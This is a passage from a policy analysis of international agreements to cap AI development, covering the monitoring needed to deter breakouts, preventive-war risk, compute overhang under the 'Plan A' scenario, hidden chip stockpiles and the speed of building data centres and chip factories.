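Violators can also lower the detection rate by hiding better. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates secret weapons programmes, with the odds of detection depending on whether concealment or detection technology is ahead. The model assumes a 50% chance of detection when the two are level. If detection came in time, that would be more than enough to deter a violator with Gan's payoffs. But a country could start cheating because its concealment had improved, even if inspections stayed the same.

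### Deterrence and safety

A cap can deter cheating even when a cheater would probably succeed. With monitoring at the deterrence threshold, a breakout succeeds 68% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on the length of the breakout window, because a shorter window requires proportionally more monitoring.

This is tolerable only if nobody attempts a breakout. A rational government with Gan's payoffs would have no reason to, but a real one may misjudge its chances of getting caught, or care more about winning than the model assumes. In the proliferation simulation, breakout attempts occur once every 20 years on average. If attempts on an AI cap were as frequent and each had a 68% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one successful breakout in ten years would be 29%, compared with 0.5% if each had a 1% chance.

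To hold the chance of success to a tolerated level β (beta), the monitoring must satisfy:

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

For 1%, ln(100) is 4.6, so the average time to a finding must be the window divided by 4.6, or about a day and a half for a one-week window.

| Window | Findings a month needed to deter | Average time to a finding, to deter | Monitoring needed to deter ÷ most the parties would pay for | Average time to a finding, for 1% success |
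|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 31 months | 0.6 | 2.6 months |
| 6.89 months | 0.056 | 18 months | 1 | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.38 | 2.6 months | 7 | 6.6 days |
| 1 week | 1.7 | 18 days | 30 | 1.5 days |
| 1 day | 12 | 2.6 days | 210 | 5 hours |

Meeting the 1% standard takes 12 times as much monitoring as deterrence does. Even with a 12-month window, meeting it would cost about seven times what the countries Gan describes would pay. If those countries spent all they were willing to, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time.

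Harsher penalties can replace some of the monitoring needed for deterrence, but they don't help stop a party that cheats anyway. Suppose the response left a cheat with a payoff of −5 instead of 1.0. An 8.5% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter cheating, but the few who tried anyway would succeed more than nine times out of ten. With a one-week breakout window, even that chance of detection would require seven times as much monitoring as the parties would pay for. A party that relies on penalties also assumes that its rival has made the same calculation.

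### Whether the victim would respond

A finding deters nobody if the other side would rather not act on it. Restarting development gives the victim R, and waiting gives it S. The threat is therefore credible only if R is greater than S, or in terms of the underlying quantities:

chance of surviving a race × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + extra risk of catastrophe × value of survival

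With Gan's numbers, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. The right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the victim responds. The margin isn't large. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40%, with everything else unchanged, the victim would do better to let the cheat win.

Gan also runs the game with the much higher catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario. With these risks, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. At first, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has lowered the risk of a race enough.

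The more dangerous a race would be, the more both sides gain from a cap, but the less believable it is that either would respond to a violation by racing. The agreement could instead rely on a response that does not involve racing, such as cutting power to the violator's chips. The victim would still have to prefer that response to waiting, given the risk of retaliation.

Models differ on how bad it is to wait. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the country that comes second to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is dominated in every domain and gets close to nothing. In Gan's game, lowering S from 0.6 to 0 raises the victim's gain from responding from 0.4 to 1.0, which makes its threat more credible. The monitoring needed to deter doesn't change, because S does not appear in ξ.

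### When deciding and acting take too long

Since w is breakout time minus the decision and execution delays, it reaches zero when those delays add up to the breakout time. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − exp(0) = 0 for any value of m. If a breakout takes three weeks, and governments need two weeks to decide and one to act, even a sensor that reported the violation with complete certainty the moment it started would not give them enough time to stop it.

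A delay can greatly increase the monitoring needed even if it doesn't close the window. If the same governments faced a four-week breakout, they would have a one-week window. Deciding one week sooner would double that window and halve the monitoring they need. Saving a week would lengthen a 12-month window by only about 2%. As breakout gets faster, it therefore makes sense to put more effort into speeding up the response and comparatively less into better detection.

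Threats of military attack have the same limit. Some strategists propose that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or bomb AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that a side that can finish building superintelligence before the attack arrives will then be able to prevent the attack.

Gan also finds that the window would be zero from the first day if two countries had equally capable AI and any lead were decisive, because any secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once. No finite amount of monitoring would then deter cheating. An agreement between equals therefore depends on a small lead not being decisive. At Gan's monitoring cost, even a breakout that takes six months to become decisive is too fast, because the critical window is longer than six months.

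### Other payoffs

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so it is worth checking how much depends on them. Some of the cases below are Gan's own, and the rest follow from the formulas:

| Change | Critical window | Monitoring needed for a one-week window ÷ most the parties would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 30 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 15 |
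| Both countries do equal safety research, so cooperating is safer | 5.44 months | 24 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of 50% | 11.15 months | 48 |
| An unanswered breakout pays 10 instead of 3.2 | 32 months | 140 |

The critical window varies widely, so the 6.89-month figure should not guide any real negotiation. The window can also lengthen when AI is less dangerous. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the countries' gains from cooperating are so small that they justify the agreement for only about the first three days.

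The finding that one week is too short is more robust, but it doesn't hold for all payoffs. One week can be enough if a successful breakout is worth barely more than cooperating. With the payoff for a successful breakout (T) at 3.2, the payoff for cooperating (C) would have to rise from 2.5 to 3.16. A party with limited goals might have payoffs like these, but governments that see AI as the key to military dominance probably don't.

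If the payoff from breaking out is very large, deterrence requires almost as low a chance of success as safety does. With an unanswered breakout worth 100, the chance must be below 1.5% for deterrence, close to the 1% safety standard. The 68% figure therefore applies when breaking out is only moderately better than cooperating.

If cheating is worthwhile when nobody responds, halving the window doubles the monitoring needed, whatever the exact payoffs. If the window is zero, no amount of monitoring is enough. The average detection time of a day and a half, which limits cheating to a 1% chance of success in a one-week window, depends only on the assumption of a constant detection rate.

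The game also has only one round, which could make it too pessimistic or too optimistic. Countries that expect to renew the agreement many times have more to lose by cheating. But Gan counts the risk of catastrophe only at the end of the round. If the risk built up from the start of a violation, late detection would hurt the cheating country less, and deterrence would need more monitoring.

### Attacking first when nobody has cheated

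Monitoring at the deterrence threshold does not rule out a race. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 0.73 on average from pausing and 1.0 from racing, so it races. Either mutual restraint or a race can last if both countries expect it. A country that thinks its rival is 50% likely to cheat would need monitoring 44% above the threshold before it preferred to pause.

A more violent possibility is that one side attacks the other before any violation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how this can be rational. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. But a state that is about to become much stronger cannot commit to that division, because nothing will hold it to its promise once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

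Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase by Δ (delta), and that fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

The left side of the inequality is what the attacker gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of winning would otherwise shift by more than 25 percentage points. A breakout that takes one party from an even chance to near-certain victory is a shift of about 50 points, so its rival gains by attacking first whenever fighting would destroy less than about a third of the value. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to justify an attack.

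The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions along the way to keep the other from attacking, because each step is smaller than what the two states would together lose by fighting. A short breakout time removes those intermediate steps. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works the same way, because a state that chooses to talk instead of attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

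In Powell's models, both sides have complete information, so better monitoring does not solve the problem by itself. It can even bring war closer by confirming a state's fears. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote about Hitler's designs on land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

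However, most large shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons, not from economic growth that nobody controls. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that this changes the result. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to present its new power as a fait accompli, and its rivals may strike without conclusive evidence. This is a strong argument for monitoring a cap on AI, because building and using chips is also a decision that others could observe and deter.

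Monitoring works only if there is time to act on it. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that the model depends on a lag between investing and gaining power from the investment, which leaves time for prevention. That lag plays the same role as breakout time. If it is shorter than the time needed to prepare an attack, seeing the investment does not help, and the remaining options are to act before there is anything to see or to accept the risk.

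According to Powell, a state may also attack because paying to deter its rival forever costs more than one attempt to eliminate the threat. This motive does not depend on shifts in power. Monitoring that costs 30 times what the parties gain from it would be a similar ongoing expense.

An attack may not resolve the commitment problem, though. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account never specifies how fighting resolves it. Bombing data centres, like the 2025 strikes on Iran, could delay a rival without making its later promises any more reliable.

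Researchers disagree about how likely such a war is. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Both judgements concern a situation that has never occurred. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that governments have a practical reason for restraint, because no obvious threshold in a rival's AI progress marks when to attack. A cap would create such a threshold, which could make a threat to respond to cheating more believable but also give a nervous government a clearer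 reason to strike.

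## How fast existing compute could be turned into an advantage

A party may be able to break a cap on AI development by switching chips that already serve customers to forbidden research. The closest equivalent in Iran was its stored centrifuges, which one think tank assumed would take four months to reinstall. Chips in a working data centre need only different software, so switching them should take far less time. Breakout time would depend mostly on how many chips the party holds and how much those chips speed up AI research.

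### The overhang in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other. It presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario shows how a large compute overhang could build up. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

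From about 2030, the two governments hold back new algorithms but let companies keep installing chips in data centres that both sides audit. AI still improves, mostly because companies can train and run larger models. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace until the pause in the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause.

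The plan restrains software and not hardware for three reasons. Algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to hidden projects. Large models that reason in readable text are also probably easier to oversee than smaller, cleverer ones that don't. Finally, the growing stock of chips gives both countries a reason to stay in the deal, because it runs AI workers that make them much richer.

But only the agreement keeps these chips from doing AI research. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, compares the chips to flammable buildings put up next to a fire that the city has only just halted. If the agreement broke down, an intelligence explosion would have far more compute to run on than if nobody had signed it.

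Plan A also builds up a software overhang. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could therefore choose from the banned algorithms and start using them almost immediately. Over the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion, so there would be more parties to monitor.

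### From a year to a day

Forethought estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be after several years of Plan A. Under the plan, the world's compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at the faster rate multiply compute by 126, which Forethought rounds to 100. One more fast year and six slow ones, at the middle of the slower range, multiply it by about another 80, which Forethought also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world therefore has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

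Forethought then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25. An explosion that would have taken a year would take 15 days. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps, so the speed-up is 625 and the same explosion would take 14 hours.

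The slow years make the 2040 figure uncertain even if the rule is right. Across the range for 2034 to 2040, total compute grows by a factor of 2,500 to 40,000, which shortens the year to 37 hours at the low end of growth and five hours at the high end.

These figures also assume the whole world's compute, but a violator would have only its own. In Forethought's scenario, the United States has 80% of compute and China 8% before the deal, and they have 35% and 20% in 2040. If the original one-year figure assumed all the compute in the United States before the deal, the United States would need about 25 hours in 2040 and China about 37. Splitting up the chips makes less difference than one might expect because total compute has grown so much.

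Forethought attributes the fivefold figure to the AI Futures Project and does not derive it. It implies that research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7, so doubling the compute makes research about 62% faster. A figure below ten is plausible because more compute runs more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and some of that work is bound to duplicate other work or wait for it. But applying the same figure four times assumes that the fourth tenfold increase in compute speeds up research by as large a factor as the first. Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so a tenfold increase makes research 3.2 times as fast.

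The year is also an estimate. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, written for its 2025 scenario, gave a median of about one year between an AI that codes better than the best human engineers and superintelligence, "with wide error margins". A violator in the late 2030s would start with AI that matches top human experts in every field, so it would already be partway to superintelligence and its breakout would be shorter than Forethought calculates.

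### Waiting time

Some research takes time no matter how many chips are available. In a discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody can get the result of a week-long experiment before the week is up. To compress a year of research into a day, a violator would have to get around nearly every such delay at once, without time to test whether its workarounds worked.

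Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole job takes this fraction of its original time:

s + (1 − s) / k

Suppose 5% of the year, about 18 days, consists of unavoidable waiting. With a speed-up of 25 for everything else, the explosion takes 32 days instead of 15. With a speed-up of 625, it takes 19 days instead of 14 hours, and no amount of compute can bring it below 18 days. At that speed-up, the explosion would fit into one day only if unavoidable waiting took up no more than about ten hours of the original year.

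| Compute compared with the start | Each tenfold increase makes research 5 times as fast | Each tenfold increase makes it 3.2 times as fast | 5 times as fast, but 18 days of waiting remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks | 32 days |
| 10,000 times | 14 hours | 3.7 days | 19 days |

The two-week estimate for 2033 is therefore less sensitive to the assumptions than the 14-hour estimate for 2040. Under the other assumptions in the table, the 2033 estimate rises to about a month, while the 2040 estimate could easily become several weeks. All of these times are still far shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months in Gan's example.

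Another reader in the same discussion thinks that learning causes a delay that is particularly hard to shorten, because current AI systems acquire deep new skills mainly through retraining on tasks that a computer can grade, which takes much longer than generating text. Even an AI that had ideas 100 times as fast as a person could not master an unfamiliar field until its successor had been trained. The reader concedes that a method for learning on the job would remove this obstacle, but says that none exists yet and that AI that learns slowly may have no advantage over people in finding one. Someone replied that AI may already have the technical ability to design a better successor or to work around its slow learning.

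### Whether research can feed on itself

The calculation of the speed-up also assumes that an intelligence explosion will happen. For that, AI must take over AI research, and the improvements it finds must boost research faster than new ones get harder to find.

Suppose better software lets the same chips do twice as much research. If the next doubling in efficiency requires 1.8 times as much work as the last, it takes 10% less time, and the one after that is faster again. If it requires 2.2 times as much work, it takes 10% longer, and progress gradually slows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past improvements in software that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

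Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI has automated AI research, it could make software between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before reaching physical or practical limits. The compute used for training, adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would be equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The researchers ran their model many times with values drawn from a range for each uncertain input, and the resulting estimate is wide because the inputs are so uncertain. Tom Davidson helped write this paper and also wrote the critique of Plan A, so these estimates and the critique's worry about overhang are not independent.

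The most common reason for doubting a software-driven explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If experiments limit progress, better software and more AI workers can't make up for the shortage of chips, and the explosion stops early or never begins.

This is a good argument against a rapid explosion on today's hardware, but it makes the overhang more worrying. In Plan A, the parties spend ten years installing the chips whose scarcity would have prevented the explosion. If experiments were the only limit, ten times as many chips would allow ten times as many experiments, speeding up research more than Forethought assumes. Forethought also argues that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone loses little if it becomes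 100 times as fast. But someone who expects compute bottlenecks to prevent one, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, could conclude that Plan A creates a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

As the overhang grows, the shortage of compute disappears as a bottleneck, but delays such as long training runs partly remain and give the other parties to a cap time to respond.

### Catching up with a paused leader

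Forethought asks how long a violator would need to reach superintelligence. Gan looks at a closer goal, which is how long a country that is six months behind needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped. This follower advances in two ways. It does research of its own, and it picks up what the leader already knows, through published papers, for example, or by hiring people. Gan calls the second process diffusion:

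follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to copy and diffusion slows down. If its own research stays constant at a speed a, the time it needs to close a gap G is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

Suppose the follower was keeping pace six months behind when the leader stopped, and δ is 13.3% a month. At first it closes the gap at 16.7% a month, with 13.3 points coming from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. It takes twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed, because copying slows as the gap narrows. After six months, 31% of the gap remains.

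Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the judgement that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch up. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up during that time, and Gan sets the other values so that catching up still takes 12 months. With those values, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed. Gan derived these values from the assumed lead and catch-up time, not from measurements of any real country.

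During a pause that both countries respect, the gap between them and the amount of knowledge the follower could copy stay the same. Only the follower's capacity to do its own research grows. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so this capacity doubles every year.

| Start of the violation | Follower's compute | Speed of its own research | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
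|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 1 | 1 | 81% | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 69% | 8.61 months |
| After 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 52% | 5.74 months |

(The shares after one and two years follow from Gan's formula.) Catch-up time falls much more slowly than compute grows, because extra chips at first speed up only the smaller part of the follower's progress. Catch-up time still approaches zero if the pause lasts long enough. An inspector who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change in the gap.

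The standard for detection therefore has to become stricter. If a follower starts cheating a year into the pause and the leader finds out ten months later, the leader has met the 12-month deadline that applied at the beginning, but by then the follower has been ahead for more than a month.

### How long the agreement lasts

With Gan's payoffs, the catch-up time falls to the critical window after 18.9 months, and from then on deterring a breakout costs more than the parties would pay. The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

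| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Deciding and acting take one month | 14.8 |
| Deciding and acting take two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

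The original 18.9 months assume that the leader restarts its programme the moment it finds a violation. Each month it spends deciding and acting shortens the agreement by about four months. This is because the follower's catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause, so a requirement for one more month of warning stops being met about four months sooner. Halving the cost of monitoring can compensate for this. With a two-month delay and half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 25.4. (With half the cost and no delay, the 31.8 months mark the point at which a 36-month pause would end before the follower could catch up, and the leader could simply wait.)

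Equal safety research makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides, without slowing a violator down. Both sides then have less to gain by cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring. In Gan's model, the research reduces the probability of catastrophe during a completed 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the payoffs to get the date of 25.5 months. The extension remains as long as verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

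The agreement also ends sooner when the two countries are more alike. Progress from diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a follower that relies more on its own research slows down less. If diffusion accounts for 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the initial catch-up time is 7.6 months and the agreement lasts 2.5 months. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. At Gan's monitoring cost, an agreement with that follower is never worth signing.

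Plan A deliberately makes the United States and China more alike. China's compute rises from a tenth of the American total before the deal to more than half in 2040, and every new algorithm is public. According to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie is part of what would persuade China to sign. But in Gan's model, the tie also shortens the time either country would have to respond to a breakout.

Plan A's slower growth in compute after 2033 helps somewhat. Its compute doubles about every five months until then, close to Gan's assumption, and only every one to three years afterwards. The agreement in Gan's example stops being worthwhile once the follower's research capacity has tripled. If compute doubled every 18 months, this tripling would take almost five years, about as long as Plan A's pause. But Gan's example starts from AI that automates machine-learning engineering, while Plan A pauses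 at the level of top experts. Gan assumes that AI at this higher level does research ten times as fast with the same compute, so a violator would start out much faster than in the example.

Catching up may also not be enough to win. In Gan's calibration, if a follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model. The follower then has nothing left to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because a country can use it before either side builds such AI.

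### Hidden projects

A party could also keep its declared chips within the rules and cheat with a hidden stock. Plan A includes a branch in which China does this with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of a percent of the world's total in the scenario, which is about 200 million at the start of 2029, with about half used for AI research. The planners' median estimate of what China could divert was higher, at 1.5 million, but it did not account for the chance that somebody would find the chips later.

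Half a million is a plausible number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's compute at the time, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had. An agreement with inspectors and joint control of chip factories should make diversion harder, but its records would not include chips that were already missing when it began.

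A project of this size would progress slowly. An AI Futures reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It also couldn't easily use the expert-level AIs that are legal for its research, because monitors check what those AIs are asked to do. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would take "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

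Forethought's rule gives a similar answer when applied in reverse. Thirty times less compute makes research about 11 times slower, so a year of work takes 11 years. With the square root that Gan assumes, it takes five and a half. If research depends strongly on compute, a breakout with all declared chips is extremely fast and a hidden project is very slow. Weaker dependence gives the others more time to respond to an open breakout but makes a hidden project more dangerous. Plan A's critics and defenders therefore need to use the same value for both scenarios.

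The speed also depends heavily on how advanced AI is when the deal begins. *Additional research for Plan A* says that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. It describes a start one year before that, as in the scenario, as fairly comfortable, and an even earlier one as preferable. A project that begins with better models and algorithms has less left to do, so the shortage of chips holds it back for less time.

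The estimate of a decade would also be too long if somebody discovered a far more efficient way to build AI. One reader of *Additional research for Plan A* pointed out that a human brain may do the equivalent of about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) a second. At that rate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run well over a million simulated brains if anybody knew how. The planners answer that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare, and that people have long tried to build brain-like AI without success. That record makes a breakthrough unlikely in any given year, but the hidden project would have more than ten years to find one or copy one from public research.

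The planners estimate about a 10% chance that a hidden project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. Both figures are judgements, but they imply that a breakdown, which is when the overhang would cause harm, is about five times as likely as a successful secret project.

The overhang would help the other parties against a hidden project, though. If they found one in time, they could use their own far larger stock of chips for AI research and pull ahead within weeks. They would then be running the fast intelligence explosion that the agreement was meant to prevent, so they would be reluctant to do this.

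### Capping chips instead of software

To avoid a compute overhang, Forethought suggests that the parties stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, a freeze on compute would keep the gap, the diffusion and the follower's own research capacity as they were on the first day.

The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* lists a version that limits mainly compute among those worth working out in detail, and says it would be easier to enforce. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, whereas an algorithm can fit into a short document. In a discussion of the project's announcement, one commenter thought heavily restricting the supply of compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years.

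One drawback is that software improvements leak. Suppose algorithms became twice as efficient every year and every improvement reached a hidden project. After five years, its chips could do the work of 32 times as many, which would cancel out the thirtyfold disadvantage that made the project slow. Hidden chips would also be a larger share of the world total if everyone else had stopped adding chips. Plan A scales up compute largely to avoid this.

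Better secrecy would slow the leaks. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3, although growth matters more as the pause goes on. Forethought also proposes that legitimate developers concentrate on algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute, and that they design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. But secrecy conflicts with Plan A's requirement that research be public so that everyone can check how dangerous it is.

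The other drawback is that AI built this way may be harder to oversee. A developer with few chips has more reason to use neuralese, in which a model reasons in long strings of numbers that nobody can read directly. With plenty of chips, it could get high performance from a huge model that writes out its reasoning in words, which people and other AIs can read. Forethought calls this drawback "a big deal", but expects people will have to learn to control such systems eventually under either plan. With a hardware cap, they would have to do so earlier and with help from less capable AI.

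Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with the hardware cap because it is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be too hard to control, the parties can build more data centres, although this takes a while. If they build the data centres first and then find that they can't detect or stop a breakout in time, they would have to destroy equipment that much of their economies depended on. This is a persuasive argument against letting compute grow a hundredfold before anyone has shown that the monitoring works.

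A hardware cap would leave in place the chips that exist when it begins. In Plan A's scenario, these chips are already enough for an intelligence explosion lasting about a year, and the explosion would take less time as the permitted software improved.

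## How fast new capacity can be built, and how large a lead is decisive

A party can switch chips in working data centres to forbidden research almost at once. If it wants more chips, factories or robots, it must first build them. Construction is slow enough today to give the other parties many months to respond, but that may change if AI and robots take over manufacturing.

### Data centres and electricity

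The fastest builder so far is xAI, now called SpaceXAI. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months, and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. But the same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the doubled size, which leaves 154 days for the second stage, not 92. Epoch AI dates the two stages about five and a half months apart.

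A gigawatt site, which draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, takes longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt, including projections for unfinished sites. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its second site, Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records what happened:

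| Date | Months since land clearing began | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 7.7 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 13.3 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 15.5 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30% to the power that computing equipment uses. The whole site therefore passed one gigawatt between April and June 2026, one to three and a half months later than xAI had projected. These dates are approximate because they come from satellite images and company filings.

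xAI saved time by starting with an existing building. It also installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there. For a new building, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after the roof is complete for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

Even building at this near-record pace changes the balance of compute between large countries only slightly. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, and its capacity in June 2026 was about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A country that already had 5% of the world's chips serving customers could switch them to research without building anything.

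Building times also affect how quickly members of an agreement should be able to leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an outside state that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12, so Finke recommends that members give four months' notice of withdrawal. That is shorter than the notice period in about seven out of ten comparable agreements. Even so, if the outside state matched the fastest build, members would have to detect the construction and give notice on its first day to be free of the agreement when the data centre opened.

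Electricity supply limits which countries could break out by building new data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. France or Britain could host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but would have to spend years building power plants to match the American total.

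### Chip factories

If the other parties can stop chip deliveries, a violator that has finished a data centre's building and power supply still has no new compute. Chips also account for most of a data centre's cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware.

Chip deliveries are relatively easy to stop because few companies can make the necessary parts. As *How to Catch a GPU* explains, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The parties could track every new chip through this supply chain, or halt production if tracking failed.

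A violator would need years to replace the chip supply chain. Even TSMC, which has more experience than anyone, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there only in late 2024. A newcomer would also have to develop its own lithography machines and memory. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, secret factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex. If the cap had to be lowered, a violator might be able to exceed it with chips from simpler factories, which would be easier to hide.

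China is trying to build more of this chain at home. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A domestic supply is slower, but foreign governments can't cut it off as easily.

Relying on the bottleneck also means relying on the governments that control it. A country that hosts one of the key suppliers could break the agreement and divert that supplier's output to itself. The other host countries could refuse to sell it the remaining parts, but it would keep whatever it had stockpiled.

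### Factories that build factories

Today, a country that doubles its number of factories also needs roughly twice as many workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that AI able to do all human cognitive work could also control robots, because remote work already demands skills such as spatial reasoning and real-time control. Factories could then build the robots that staff them, so output could grow exponentially without any new technology.

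Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast new capacity can be built from US government input-output tables. These record what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017, and so show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder replaces the human labour in this data with robots and chips, then uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes back into production.

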